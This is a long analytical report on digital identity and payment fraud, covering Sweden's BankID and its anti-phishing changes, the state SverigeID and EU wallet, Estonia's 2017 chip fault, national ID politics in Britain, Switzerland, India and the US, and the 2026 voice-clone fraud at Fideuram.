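Personal numbers are largely public in Sweden, so for years a criminal could start a BankID login by typing a victim's number into a bank's website. The victim's app displayed a genuine request, and the criminal, already on the phone posing as the bank's "security department", told the victim to approve it.

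In December 2023, BankID announced that organisations would have to remove this method by 1 May 2024 (BankID, 2023). A customer who logs in on a computer now scans an animated QR code with the app, and a criminal who has only a phone line cannot show the victim a code to scan. According to BankID's current developer guide, the service has to redraw the code every second, and each login request expires after 30 seconds.

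When the website and the app are on the same phone, the website opens the app with a one-time token. A criminal could start a login, put the token in a link and send it to the victim. BankID therefore tells services to compare the internet address of the device that started the login with that of the device that approved it. The addresses would normally differ in this attack, but a service must make the comparison to detect it.

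A fake website could still use software to copy the animated code from the real one as it changes, though this takes more work than a phone call. The Norwegian developer Snorre Garmann judged Swedish BankID more resistant to phishing than Norway's, which is a separate system with the same name. In Digi.no's *BankID* (2026), Øyvind Westby Brekke, who heads the company behind the Norwegian system, replied that such comparisons have little value because outsiders do not know the architecture in detail. Neither compared the two systems' fraud rates.

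Criminals can avoid all these technical defences by persuading customers to log in and make the payment themselves. Stockholm police analysed about 5,000 reported phone frauds and found that callers targeted older women in wealthy areas and researched them before ringing (Staunstrup, 2026, *Kartlagda i förväg*). Language models make this kind of research cheaper.

The advice Sweden's BankID gives customers is hard to reconcile with its phone function. The issuer declaration tells them never to use their BankID at someone else's request, and to treat any such request from a caller claiming to be the bank as attempted fraud. Yet the phone function lets a company call customers and ask them to use their BankID. Norway's BankID avoids this contradiction by limiting its call-centre function to calls that customers make, and it does not allow texted codes as a fallback, according to BankID's *Safe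 Conversation / Sikker samtale*. A Swedish bank could adopt the same rule and tell customers that it will never ask them to use their BankID when it calls them.

### What fraud costs, and who pays

Swedish police put the total proceeds of fraud at 5.7 billion kronor, about $575 million, according to TechSpot's *Sweden launches campaign telling people to be ruder* (2026). This figure covers every kind of fraud, so the proceeds of fraud through BankID are at most that amount. Divided by BankID's 7.9 billion uses in 2025, the total would be about 0.7 kronor, or seven cents, per use.

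Thousands of Swedes still lose money to BankID fraud, but criminals now make less from each one. *Svenskar förlorar tusentals kronor via BankID* (Habbe, 2026) reports a drop from 92,500 to 37,800 kronor, figures so small that they must be averages rather than totals. Habbe connects the drop with the blocks, warnings and other controls on large transfers that banks began to introduce about two years earlier. BankID's ban on starting logins with a personal number took effect at about the same time, so the averages cannot separate the effects of the two changes. As with Singapore's phishing losses, though, a fall in the average size of a fraud points more towards the transfer controls.

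Who bears a loss depends on whether the law treats the payment as authorised. When a criminal makes a payment without the customer's consent, Swedish payment services law generally requires the bank to repay it. A customer who failed to protect their credentials can lose up to 400 kronor, and one who was grossly negligent up to 12,000. Only a customer whose conduct was "particularly blameworthy" bears the whole loss. In a case the Supreme Court decided in 2022, a caller posing as the bank had tricked a customer into helping with the fraud. The court did not find the customer's conduct particularly blameworthy, so the bank had to bear the loss above the cap.

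Customers who make the payment themselves have much less protection. Habbe describes an 80-year-old Nordea customer who was tricked into transferring 100,000 kronor in 2024, and the bank was cleared of responsibility. If a criminal had made the same transfer without the customer's consent, the customer would have lost at most 12,000 kronor, even if grossly negligent. In intermediate cases, the criminal prepares the payment and the customer signs it in the app, believing it is something else. BankID strengthens the bank's position in such a dispute because the app displays the text that the customer signs.

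Ulf Stenberg, chief lawyer at the homeowners' association Villaägarna, argues that banks have no financial reason to stop fraud while their customers bear the losses. The recent controls weaken that argument a little, since banks introduced them while customers were still bearing the losses, although the banks were also under growing public and political pressure. In another of Habbe's cases, a man who lost 290,000 kronor had to sue his bank even though its controls had been found deficient.

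### People without BankID

BankID reports that it covered 99.4% of people aged 18 to 67 in 2023, but that age range leaves out many of those who find apps difficult. The county administrative boards, which monitor access to basic payment services, have warned that older people, disabled people and those who don't use BankID find it hard to pay ordinary bills (Palmgren, 2026, *Har du inte BankID*).

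The requirement to have an account also excludes people whom no bank has accepted. The Riksbank's *Payments Report 2026* lists new arrivals, people with intellectual disabilities and people without a Swedish bank account among those who lack a BankID or struggle to get one. BankID's nearly universal use makes their position worse, because a company has little reason to keep a well-staffed alternative when almost every caller can identify themselves with an app. Any alternative it does keep will attract impostors.

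### Dependence on one operator

The Riksbank is also concerned that so many people depend on a single commercial company. BankID has been reliable, with a reported availability of 99.99% in 2024, or about 53 minutes of downtime in the year (BankID, 2025). But at 240 uses a second, each minute of downtime interrupts more than 14,000 logins and signatures, many of them payments.

The company and its banks can also refuse or block a service, and their rules forbid organisations from using BankID to issue any new form of identification. This rule is meant to stop a criminal from using one stolen approval to get a lasting credential elsewhere. It also means that a competitor cannot sign up customers by asking them to log in with BankID, and has to check their identity from the beginning.

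In March 2026 Biometric Update published *Sweden's BankID breached by hacker group as govt prepares e-ID launch*, which describes data that hackers were allegedly selling and an affected system said to support BankID logins at the tax agency. Such a breach affects an organisation that uses BankID, but does not give the thieves the keys on people's phones.

### The state's alternative

Sweden's parliament approved a state eID, called SverigeID, on 17 June 2026, and the law took effect on 1 December (Riksdagen, *En statlig e-legitimation*, 2026). Citizens and foreigners on the population register can apply from the year they turn nine. They don't need a bank account, but they must visit a police office and pay 500 kronor (about $50) for a new identity card, because older cards don't work with the service. They then activate SverigeID in a phone app.

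SverigeID, the state's digital ID, meets assurance level four, the highest in Sweden's scheme, while BankID meets level three. At launch, SverigeID gave access only to the police's own portal, according to Teige (2026), in *Sweden Adds a State Digital ID*. Realtid reports that 183 public bodies had signed agreements to accept it, though the agency in charge did not know how many were ready. The tax agency had asked for an exemption, saying it could take two years to connect its services through the state's chosen system, compared with a couple of weeks using its own technology.

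Banks cannot connect to SverigeID yet, and no general rule requires them to accept it. According to the bankers' association, banks have never used the eID on the identity cards that the tax agency began issuing in 2009, which is a discouraging precedent. A newcomer without a BankID can therefore pay 500 kronor for the strongest eID in the country and still be unable to use it to identify themselves when they call a bank.

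### Estonia's faulty chips in 2017

When most of a country relies on one kind of key, a single fault can affect much of the population, as happened in Estonia. The country's compulsory identity card contains a chip that signs documents and logs people in to banks, health records and government services. At the end of August 2017, researchers led from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic warned the government about a fault in chips made by the German company Infineon. The fault affected about 750,000 cards issued since October 2014, in a country of 1.3 million people.

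The cards used RSA, in which the public key is the product of two large secret prime numbers. An attacker who can work out the primes has the private key. To find primes quickly, Infineon's software looked only for numbers of a particular form:

*p* = *k* × *M* + (65537^*a* mod *M*)

Here *M* is a fixed product of many small primes, and "mod *M*" means the remainder after division by *M*. Only *k* and *a* were random, and together they allowed far fewer possibilities than a properly random prime of the same length. The pattern was also visible in the public key, so anyone could quickly tell whether a card was vulnerable.

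The researchers estimated that breaking one 2,048-bit key, the size on the Estonian cards, would cost at most about $40,000 in rented computing, and about $20,000 on average. At that price, the attack made no sense against an ordinary bank account but could be worthwhile against a minister, a judge or the owner of a company. An attacker needed only the public key, which Estonia published in a directory so that people could send each other encrypted documents.

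The government closed the directory and announced the problem on 5 September, although nobody had reported a misuse. Engineers prepared a software update that replaced each card's RSA keys with keys based on the elliptic curve P-384. On the night of 3 November the government suspended the old certificates of about 760,000 cards. People could install the update at home with a card reader or at a police service point. Demand overloaded the system at first, so doctors and others who needed their cards for essential work got priority.

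The damage was limited because the faulty chips could run a different algorithm, so most people did not need a new card. It also helped that Estonians had other eIDs, Mobile-ID and Smart-ID, which did not depend on the faulty software and which banks already accepted. Sweden could also replace eIDs without issuing new cards, because a bank can issue a new BankID to an app, but it lacks a second eID that banks accept. If it had to replace 8.7 million BankIDs in about 65 days, the time Estonia had between the warning and the suspension, banks would have to reissue about 134,000 a day. Anyone who missed the deadline would have to fall back on branches and code devices.

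The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 make such a replacement less hypothetical, although the curve under suspicion is P-256, not the P-384 curve that Estonia chose.

### What the EU wallet proves

The EU Digital Identity Wallet is the European Union's answer to dependence on a single national system. A 2024 revision of the EU's regulation on electronic identification requires each member state to offer this phone app to its residents free of charge. The app holds a person's official identity data and can store documents such as a driving licence or a diploma. Using the wallet is voluntary, but people must prove their identity at the regulation's "high" level to get one.

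A wallet can prove one fact without revealing the others, which a plastic card cannot do. This is *selective disclosure*. In one of the formats the EU has chosen, the state does not sign the person's details directly. For each detail, its computer picks a random number, called a *salt*, and calculates a fingerprint:

fingerprint = *H*(salt, name of detail, value)

*H* is impractical to reverse, like the function behind one-time codes. The state signs the whole list of fingerprints together with a public key whose matching private key only the holder's phone can use. The wallet stores the signed list, the details and the salts.

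If a shop needs to know that a customer is over 18, the wallet sends the signed list, plus the salt and value for "over 18" alone. The shop's software calculates the fingerprint from that salt and value, checks that it is on the list, and checks the state's signature. The phone also signs a fresh challenge, which proves that nobody has copied the list from another person's wallet. The shop sees the other fingerprints but cannot work out the values behind them, because it does not have their salts. If the fingerprints were unsalted, the shop could calculate them for all 36,500 or so dates in the past century and find the one that matched the customer's date of birth.

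Even with selective disclosure, two shops can discover that they served the same person, because both receive the same signed list. States can reduce this risk by issuing each wallet a batch of lists and having it use each list only once. Privacy researchers have pressed for stronger mathematical methods that would make every proof look different.

Selective disclosure is less useful to a bank opening an account, since the law requires it to collect the customer's name, date of birth and other details. The bank does benefit from receiving data digitally signed by a government, because an AI-generated passport image cannot reproduce that signature.

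### Deadlines and deliveries

Member states must provide a wallet by late December 2026. A year later, banks must accept it from customers who ask to use it, as must companies in several other sectors where the law or a contract requires strong authentication. Small businesses are exempt.

Sweden will begin issuing wallets in 2029, according to Realtid, more than two years after its deadline. A wallet needs an eID at the highest trust level behind it, as Riksbank's *Payments Report 2025* (2025) explains, and Sweden had none until SverigeID. Germany set its launch for 2 January 2027, just over a week late. Italy has offered an "IT-Wallet" inside its public-services app since December 2024, with a digital driving licence and health card. Such a national app does not by itself fulfil the regulation, which requires an accredited body to certify the wallet and the state to notify it to the European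 Commission. Counts of countries that "have a wallet" often mix certified wallets with national apps.

| | BankID | SverigeID | EU wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who issues it | The customer's bank | Swedish police | Each member state or a provider it approves |
| What the holder needs | Personal number and Swedish bank account | Police visit and a new identity card | An eID or identity check at the "high" level |
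| Swedish banks' position in December 2026 | Accept it | Cannot connect yet | Must accept it from late December 2027 |

Banks must accept wallets from every member state, so a Swedish bank may have to let a German customer log in with a German wallet before Sweden's own wallet is available.

### Could a caller use the wallet?

The EU's technical specifications describe two ways to present a wallet: over the internet to a website or app, and in person over a short-range connection such as Bluetooth. They contain no equivalent of BankID's phone function, in which the bank starts a request using the customer's personal number and the app prompts the customer to say who made the call.

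A bank could improvise by having its agent send a request to the bank's app during the call, which the customer could then open the wallet to approve. The wallet would show the bank's name and the details requested, and the bank would receive a signed proof within seconds. A link in a text message would also work, but criminals could imitate it.

Either way, the proof would show whose wallet responded but not who was speaking, so the two-caller scheme would work as it does with an ordinary app prompt. A bank that wanted the protection of BankID's question would have to add a similar question to its own app.

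The wallet is more promising for account recovery. A customer who has lost their phone first restores the wallet, using whatever identity check the state requires. They then present it to the bank's app and register a new passkey. The call-centre agent only has to explain the procedure, without judging whether the caller is genuine. If the bank accepts the wallet only when it is on the same phone as the bank's app, an impostor using another phone cannot complete the recovery by getting the real customer to approve a request.

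## National digital identity and its political obstacles: Britain, Switzerland, India and the United States

A bank can use a state-backed eID to restore a customer's access only if the customer has one. Swedish banks built BankID, and EU law requires every member state to offer a wallet. Elsewhere, voters, ministers and judges have often rejected national schemes. Britain has cancelled two since 2010, and Swiss voters rejected one eID law before accepting another by less than one percentage point. India had enrolled most of its people before its Supreme Court ruled on how companies could use the system. The United States has no national credential.

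### Britain: identity cards, Verify and the plan of 2025

Britain's Identity Cards Act 2006 created a card and a National Identity Register, a central database designed to hold each person's addresses, fingerprints and other details, plus a log of each time an organisation checked them. Ministers planned to enrol people who applied for passports, so most of the population would have joined without asking for a card. British citizens could buy the card for £30 from late 2009. The coalition government that took office in May 2010 cancelled the scheme, and Parliament repealed the Act that year. The Home Office had issued fewer than 15,000 cards, according to the National Audit Office's *Managing digital identity* (2026).

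Under the next scheme, GOV.UK Verify, users picked a private company, which checked their documents and records and then vouched for them to government websites. A 2019 audit found that only 48% of people who tried to sign up succeeded, against a forecast of 90%. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found that Verify had missed all its original performance targets. In July 2018, government project reviewers had recommended closing it, but it lasted until 2023, when it had almost 10 million accounts and only 27 online services used it.

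Verify also left government departments to find each verified person in their own files, where John Smith might appear as "J. Smith" at an old address. The National Audit Office calls this step *matching*. It is easy in Sweden, because BankID gives the bank the personal number under which it already files the customer. Britain's health, tax and driving records each use a different number. A British bank that accepted a state eID would therefore have to match names, birth dates and addresses at least once, and a mistake could attach one person's credential to another person's account.

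In September 2025 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced a digital ID for all citizens and legal residents. It would contain a name, date of birth, nationality and residency status, and a photograph, according to Computer Weekly. By the end of the parliament in 2029, employers would have to check it before hiring anyone. Starmer said that nobody without one would be able to work, according to Global Government Forum's *MPs urge UK government to rebuild trust following digital ID launch ‘fiasco’*.

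Britain's digital ID plan was meant to reduce illegal working, but employers already had to check documents. In *Andy Burnham’s ID card surprise is very unsurprising*, a comment for the Institute for Government, a think tank, Dunlop and Rutter point out that ministers never explained why employers in the shadow economy would check digital IDs more diligently. They add that Downing Street developed the plan in secret, without a budget or a mention in the governing party's manifesto.

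A petition against the plan gathered 2.98 million signatures, according to a summary of the Home Affairs Committee's *Mandatory to manageable* (2026). It was the second-largest parliamentary petition on record (SC Media, *UK government scraps controversial digital ID card scheme*, 2026). In January 2026 the government dropped the compulsory ID but still intended to make employers do right-to-work checks digitally. By March it was consulting on a free, voluntary ID in a phone app, now meant mainly to make public services easier to access.

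Andy Burnham's spokesperson announced on 18 July 2026, two days before Burnham became prime minister, that he would scrap the digital ID scheme, according to an AFP report carried by New Vision, *UK's next PM scraps digital ID scheme* (2026). Burnham had been the junior Home Office minister responsible for introducing identity cards in the 2000s, and days after Starmer announced the new plan, he warned that it too might take a great deal of time and come to nothing. He told his first cabinet meeting that the cancellation was a matter of "reprioritisation", according to PoliticsHome's *Confusion In Whitehall Over Burnham Plan To Scrap Digital ID* (2026).

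The government's official forecaster had estimated the scheme's cost at £1.8 billion, and PoliticsHome reported that the government had spent £15 million before the cancellation. Burnham said the savings would help cut household energy bills. Dunlop and Rutter reply that the spending review never funded the scheme, so there is no money to redirect.

Other parts of Britain's digital identity system continue, including GOV.UK One Login and the market in private identity checks, which Biometric Update described as the bulk of the system. One Login had 13 million users by January 2026, but it is a sign-in for government services. The government is also developing a phone wallet for official documents such as driving licences. At the end of June 2026, an official register listed 64 certified services from 47 providers, most of them private companies that check identity, age or the right to work.

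A British bank can buy a check from one of these companies, but it cannot ask every caller for the same state credential, and no law requires banks or shops to accept a digital one. The Department for Work and Pensions, too, still uses knowledge questions to verify some benefit claimants, drawing on its own records and the tax authority's.

### Switzerland: the same idea with a different issuer

The Swiss parliament passed its first eID law in 2019. Private companies would have issued the credential. An alliance of the Social Democrats, the Greens, digital activists and consumer groups collected enough signatures to force a referendum, and in March 2021, 64% of voters rejected the law, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Switzerland’s Trek Toward a National Digital Identity System* (2026). Many of the campaigners wanted an eID. In a survey cited in Heise's *Switzerland*, 87%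 of respondents favoured one, but most wanted the state to issue it.

According to Swissinfo, politicians from all camps then proposed a public version that would collect little data and store it in a decentralised way. Parliament passed the new law in 2024.

| | Law rejected in 2021 | Law approved in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who issues the eID | Private companies | The federal government |
| Who runs the system | Private companies | The federal government |
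| Where the holder's eID data sits | With the private issuer | On the holder's phone |
| Vote | 64% against | 50.39% in favour |

Switzerland's second eID is free and voluntary, according to the government's *e-ID Act*. *Switzerland Says Yes to E-ID* (2025), a summary by the law firm Bär & Karrer, confirms that the eID is stored on the holder's phone instead of in a central database. The state still keeps its ordinary registers of citizens and identity documents, and takes the eID's details from them.

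The redesigned eID addressed the main complaint of 2021 but won approval only narrowly. Turnout on 28 September 2025 was 49.55%, according to the Swiss government's *e-ID law approved at the ballot box* (2025), so about a quarter of the electorate voted for the eID. Some opponents now feared that the voluntary credential would become unavoidable. Lukas Reimann, a member of parliament from the right-wing Swiss People's Party, promised to fight any proposal to make digital services mandatory, and the leader of the No campaign wanted privacy guarantees written into law, according to SwissCommunity.

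The Swiss government tried to win over the other half of the voters by choosing single-use credentials to stop companies from tracking people. But parliament had cut the 2026 budget by 1.7 million francs, and the government shelved a federal back-up service, links to foreign eIDs and the option of keeping the eID in a company's wallet.

Switzerland's eID was due on 1 December 2026, but on 30 June the government postponed it without a new date, citing AI. According to its *New Timeline for the Introduction of the e-ID and the Trust Infrastructure* (2026), officials wanted better detection of deepfakes when people apply online and stronger protection against malware on their phones.

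A deepfake that passed the online eID application would do far more harm than a cloned voice on one bank call, because the impostor would hold a genuine credential, signed by the state, in the victim's name. Every organisation that checked the signature would find it valid, and a bank that accepted the eID for account recovery would replace the customer's passkey with the impostor's.

The risk also returns whenever someone changes phones, because the eID is tied to one device and the holder must apply again. An impostor can pretend to be a holder with a new phone. Applying in person would rule out deepfakes, but it would require the travel and staff time that defeated the US Social Security Administration's plan.

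The Swiss government still expects to open the supporting infrastructure in the first half of 2027, which would allow electronic driving licences and other documents. As of 4 December 2026, it had set no date for the eID itself (Inside IT, *Bundesrat definiert Digitalstrategie für 2027*, 2026). Two participants in the government's consultation have proposed a reduced "E-ID to Go" for age checks in the meantime (Inside IT, *Bund sucht Leitung E-ID*, 2026), but this would not help a bank that needs to confirm a customer's name.

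According to Biometric Update, the Swiss banks' association has asked that the finished eID count as a full identity document online and offline, and that banks be allowed to skip extra steps such as address checks or a transfer from an existing account. Skipping these steps would make it easier to open an account, but they might catch an impostor who had fraudulently obtained an eID through the online application. A Lucerne university study found four in five small and medium-sized firms unprepared for the eID, according to Netzwoche's *Die E-ID kommt später als geplant* (2026).

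### India: one number for more than a billion people

India's Aadhaar is a 12-digit number linked to a person's fingerprints, iris scans and photograph in a central database. The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) issued the first number in 2010 and has since issued about 1.4 billion. Residents can get one whether or not they are citizens.

UIDAI uses the biometrics for two jobs of very different difficulty. When somebody enrols, it compares them with everyone already in the database to make sure that they have no other number. If *N* is the number of people on file and *f* the false match rate of one comparison, the expected number of false matches is

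*N* × *f*

With 1.4 billion people on file, a false match rate of one in a billion would still produce 1.4 false matches for every new applicant. One fingerprint is far too inaccurate for this, so UIDAI collects all ten, plus both irises. Later authentication is much easier because the person gives their number with a fingerprint, and UIDAI compares the print with only one record before answering yes or no. A false match rate of one in 10,000 is then low enough to keep out most strangers.

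India's government first used Aadhaar numbers for welfare payments, then in 2017 told people to link their bank accounts and mobile phones to them. In September 2018 the Supreme Court, by four judges to one, upheld the system for welfare and income tax but struck down compulsory linking of bank accounts and phones. It also struck down the provision that let private companies demand Aadhaar authentication under a contract. The dissenting judge, D. Y. Chandrachud, would have struck down the whole law, partly because the government had passed it as a money bill, which the upper house cannot block.

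India's Parliament restored some private use of Aadhaar within a year. A 2019 amendment lets banks and phone companies authenticate customers through Aadhaar if the customer chooses it, but they must accept other documents from customers who decline. Rules issued in January 2025 let other private organisations seek approval for uses that serve the public interest.

Banks gained a cheap way to open accounts. With the customer's consent, UIDAI sends the bank the person's name, address and photograph, so a forged card is no use. Customers can give consent with a fingerprint or with a code sent to the phone number on UIDAI's records. An impostor can talk a customer into reading out the code, so the Reserve Bank of India limits accounts opened remotely with a code. They may hold no more than 100,000 rupees, a little over $1,000, and the bank must complete fuller checks within a year.

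Fingerprints are also vulnerable because they can be copied. Under the Aadhaar Enabled Payment System, villagers can withdraw cash from a shopkeeper with a small terminal by naming their bank, giving their Aadhaar number and scanning a finger, with no card or PIN. This has brought banking to places without branches. But Indian land registries used to publish property deeds carrying both the owner's fingerprints and Aadhaar number. Criminals copied the prints from the deeds, moulded them in silicone and emptied the owners' accounts without having to break into UIDAI's database.

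As with cloned voices, the system's accuracy in telling strangers apart did not protect anyone against copied fingerprints. In 2023 UIDAI added software that checks for signs of a live finger. Holders who know about the option can also lock their biometrics, so that no fingerprint works until they unlock them. Since January 2026 the Reserve Bank has also required banks to vet more carefully the shopkeepers who operate the terminals.

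None of this identifies a person on the telephone. A twelve-digit Aadhaar number does not prove who a caller is, because photocopies showing it may be in many offices. An ordinary phone call also cannot transmit a fingerprint scan.

### The United States: fifty issuers and no national card

Nearly every American bank uses the Social Security number, though it was never meant to prove identity. For a quarter of a century the government printed "not for identification" on Social Security cards, but banks, employers and hospitals used the number anyway. The National Audit Office cites it as a warning, because thieves can attack the many databases that hold copies.

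In the United States, the states issue the identity documents that people show at counters. Conservatives who distrust Washington and civil liberties groups on the left have opposed proposals to replace these documents with a federal credential. When Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in 2002, it specified that the law did not authorise a national identity card.

Congress compromised with the REAL ID Act of 2005, passed after the September 11 hijackers had used state driving licences to board planes. The act leaves issuing to the states but sets minimum standards for the documents applicants must show and for sharing licence records, and it lets federal agencies refuse cards that do not comply. Critics called it a national identity card in disguise, while state officials objected to the cost. Maine's legislature refused to take part in 2007, and many other states protested.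 The government repeatedly postponed enforcement, which began at airports on 7 May 2025. Since February 2026, travellers without an accepted document have been able to pay $45 for an alternative identity check.

Twenty years of dispute produced a better plastic card, which helps a bank identify a customer in a branch but not over the phone. *Mobile driving licences* could do more. The state signs the licence data, and the holder keeps the licence on a phone and can choose which details to share, as with the EU wallet. More than 250 airports accept them, according to the National Audit Office. Some states use Apple's or Google's wallet and others require their own app, so a bank would have to support several systems, and many customers have no digital licence.

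A bank may accept a mobile driving licence when opening an account if its own procedures justify the choice, but it bears the risk that an examiner will disagree. The federal rule on opening accounts requires a bank to form a reasonable belief that it knows the customer's true identity. It gives a driving licence and a passport as examples of suitable documents and also permits methods that involve no document. The rule predates mobile licences and neither mentions nor forbids them. NIST has been working with banks and technology firms on a model procedure for accepting them.

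Accepting a mobile licence by phone is harder. The agent could send a request to the caller's handset and get back a signed name and photograph, but could not check the photograph against a caller they can only hear. The two-caller scheme would work here too. The licence is more useful for recovery inside the bank's app, where the bank can also ask for a live image of the customer's face.

In January 2025, days before leaving office, President Biden ordered federal agencies to encourage the use of digital identity documents for public benefits. President Trump removed those provisions in June, and the White House argued that they would have helped illegal immigrants commit fraud. In August the Treasury asked for comments on using digital identity to detect crime involving cryptocurrency. These moves left states to continue issuing mobile licences at their own pace, with no federal credential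 in prospect.

### Proof that somebody is human

Private companies are offering substitutes. World, a project co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI, made an offer to banks in October 2026. Its basic credential shows that the holder is a human who has enrolled only once. A device called the Orb photographs a person's irises and converts the images into a code, and World checks that no earlier user has the same code. The person's phone can then prove to a website that its owner is enrolled, without giving a name.

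A bank needs to know which human is calling, and a fraudster can get the credential by having their own eyes scanned as easily as the customer can. The credential becomes useful for authentication if the bank links it to an account during an earlier, reliable identity check, but a passkey registered at that check would do much the same job.

Proof of personhood could still slow automated impostors who try each account once. If a bank allowed each human credential three failed attempts across all accounts, a criminal making 1,000 failed calls would need credentials from 334 people. Criminals could rent them, as they rent bank accounts from money mules, but this would make every call more expensive. The bank would also need another route for customers who refuse an iris scan. Regulators in several countries have objected to World's handling of biometric data.

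### Surveillance and central databases

Critics of national schemes worry about the record of each use as well as the card. If the issuer learns whenever someone opens a bank account, sees a doctor or buys alcohol, it can build up a record of that person's life, and a later government can use it in ways that nobody approved. Britain's 2006 register would have kept such a log.

India gives some support to the fear that a national identity system will spread beyond its original purpose. Aadhaar began with welfare and spread to bank accounts and phones. The Supreme Court restricted these uses, but later laws and rules let companies use it again with permission. Banks still cannot insist on Aadhaar, an important limit that remains from the court's ruling.

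Supporters can answer that a country without an eID isn't safe from surveillance either. In 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security expanded SAVE, a system for checking immigration status, so that officials could search it in bulk by Social Security number. States then used it to check their voter rolls. The government linked those records without a national eID. They can add that a signed proof of age reveals less than the passport photocopy people hand over now.

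Switzerland's second design comes closest to meeting both arguments. The issuer does not learn where people present the eID, because it is stored on the phone and each credential is used only once. Yet 49.6% of voters rejected it, so a technically sound design did not remove public distrust.

Central databases carry a separate risk, because people cannot change their fingerprints if a thief copies them. India's data has leaked in more than one way. The stolen prints came from land registries, and in 2018 a journalist at *The Tribune* reported buying access to Aadhaar holders' personal details for 500 rupees. UIDAI responded by letting people generate a temporary number to give out in place of their permanent one. Austria goes further and issues a different token for each sector, which makes it hard to match one authority's files with another's.

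A central database makes recovery easier, an advantage Swiss planners gave up. An Indian who has lost every device and document can go to an enrolment centre, where UIDAI can recognise them by their irises. A Swiss person who loses their phone must prove their identity again with documents and their face.

### Compulsion and exclusion

The case for compulsion is that an optional eID obliges banks to keep a second method of authentication, and that method attracts impostors. Low take-up also discourages businesses from accepting the eID, so people have less reason to sign up. Verify had this problem, with few services to attract users.

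In Britain, Starmer's announcement of a compulsory digital ID turned a technical project into a dispute about whether the state may stop people from working, and the voluntary version that replaced it never recovered. Nearly every adult in Sweden came to use BankID because it was useful, without any law requiring it. The National Audit Office draws the same lesson from its international comparison for countries without a history of compulsory cards. Even if digital ID were fully compulsory, banks would still need a second way to authenticate customers, because people would continue to lose phones and cards.

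Optional schemes can also become compulsory in practice. Aadhaar is officially voluntary, but Indians need it to get subsidised food and to file most income tax returns. The best evidence on how this affects people who cannot use it comes from a randomised trial by Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar, published in 2020, which covered 15 million people in the state of Jharkhand. Ration shops in some areas had to authenticate customers by fingerprint before handing over grain, while shops in other areas did not yet have to.

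The Aadhaar requirement by itself did not reduce the amount of grain that failed to reach the people entitled to it. It cut rations by 10% for people who had not previously linked an Aadhaar number. These were honest beneficiaries, and the cut was a serious loss for poor households.

Banks would exclude people in the same way, but on a smaller scale. UIDAI told the Supreme Court in 2018 that authentication failed about 12% of the time for government services and 5% of the time at banks. At the bank rate, a million honest withdrawals would produce 50,000 refusals. Worn fingerprints and poor connections cause many of these, so a refusal is weak evidence of fraud, and the shopkeeper handling the withdrawal needs another way to pay the customer.

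A digital record can also be wrong. Britain has replaced immigrants' physical residence permits with eVisas, and the Home Affairs Committee has noted warnings of "another Windrush" if errors persist. In the Windrush scandal, officials denied work, medical care and sometimes residence to people who had lived in Britain legally for decades but lacked papers. A bank, an employer and a landlord could all refuse somebody with a faulty eID. The US approach of many competing documents also excludes people, but one agency's mistake is less likely to get a person refused everywhere.

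### Cost and fraud

Britain's £1.8 billion estimate comes to about £33 per adult in total. Over the three years it covered, the scheme would have cost £600 million a year, about 76 times the £7.9 million that criminals took in 2025 through telephone banking, the type of fraud closest to caller impersonation. Supporters would have to justify the expense with other benefits, such as easier public services or fewer forged documents at account opening.

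India enrolled people for little more than a dollar each. Its government claims large savings from removing duplicate and invented beneficiaries, but the Jharkhand trial shows that such claims need care, because a beneficiary who disappears from the list may be a real person who could not authenticate. The same economists had found better results in an earlier trial in Andhra Pradesh, where biometric smartcards made welfare payments faster and reduced theft. Officials there kept paying people who had no card. This suggests that a biometric system can reduce fraud without shutting people out if they can still be paid without it, although the two programmes also differed in other ways.

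A national eID would help a bank most clearly when it opens an account or replaces lost credentials. It helps less during an ordinary call unless the country also builds something like BankID's phone function, which none of these four has. A British or American bank can get most of that function's benefit from calls started in its own app, without waiting for Parliament or Congress.

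## When the authorised person is deceived: the Fideuram transfers of 2026

A passkey, a visit to a counter or a national eID can show a bank that the right person is giving an order, but not whether somebody has lied to that person about the reason for it. In *authorised payment fraud*, a criminal deceives the person entitled to make a payment into making it. The victim may be a pensioner at home or, as at the Italian private bank Fideuram in February 2026, the bank's chairman.

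### How €95 million left the bank

Fideuram, which manages about €450 billion for clients, belongs to Intesa Sanpaolo, Italy's biggest bank. Its chairman, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Carlo Messina, Intesa's chief executive. According to Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026), the sender asked for urgent transfers to secure an international deal and said that technical problems prevented Intesa from paying directly. The total was close to €100 million, a normal size for such deals.

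Molesini then got a call from someone who sounded like Paolo Nastasi, head of the Italian arm of the law firm A&O Shearman. Molesini knew Nastasi personally and recognised the voice. The caller offered to act as intermediary. Forged emails that appeared to come from the law firm then listed the companies and foreign accounts to pay. Molesini told the finance director to go ahead, and about €95 million went out in a series of transfers, mostly to China and Hong Kong. The real Nastasi knew nothing about it, according to il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026).

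The same criminals controlled the message that gave the reason, the call that confirmed it and the emails that supplied the account numbers, so the three channels only seemed to corroborate one another.

Fideuram's internal controls raised the alarm after the money had left. A Chinese bank blocked more than €40 million and sent it back. In May a Milan judge ordered the seizure of another €13 million in a Portuguese bank. About €36 million is still missing, and the criminals have converted it into cryptocurrency. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) puts the recovered sum at roughly €53 million, while il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l’IA truffate tre banche* (2026) gives €59 million. The €6 million difference is unexplained.

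Much of this account comes from people who have not spoken publicly. The newspaper *Corriere della Sera* first reported the story on 25 September, and the other Italian reports mostly repeat its account. Reuters confirmed the outline with two unnamed sources, while Intesa and Fideuram declined to comment. The claim that AI produced the lawyer's voice comes from these sources, and none of the reports mentions a forensic analysis of the call. One of Reuters' sources said Milan prosecutors were investigating a foreign national living outside Europe on suspicion of computer fraud. Molesini, who resigned in March citing personal reasons, is not under investigation.

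Milan prosecutors are looking into two similar cases, according to il Giornale. In May a manager at another bank authorised about €24 million in a fraud that used a cloned voice, and a smaller bank lost about €2 million. Both banks recovered part of the money. The prosecutors had not linked the three cases.

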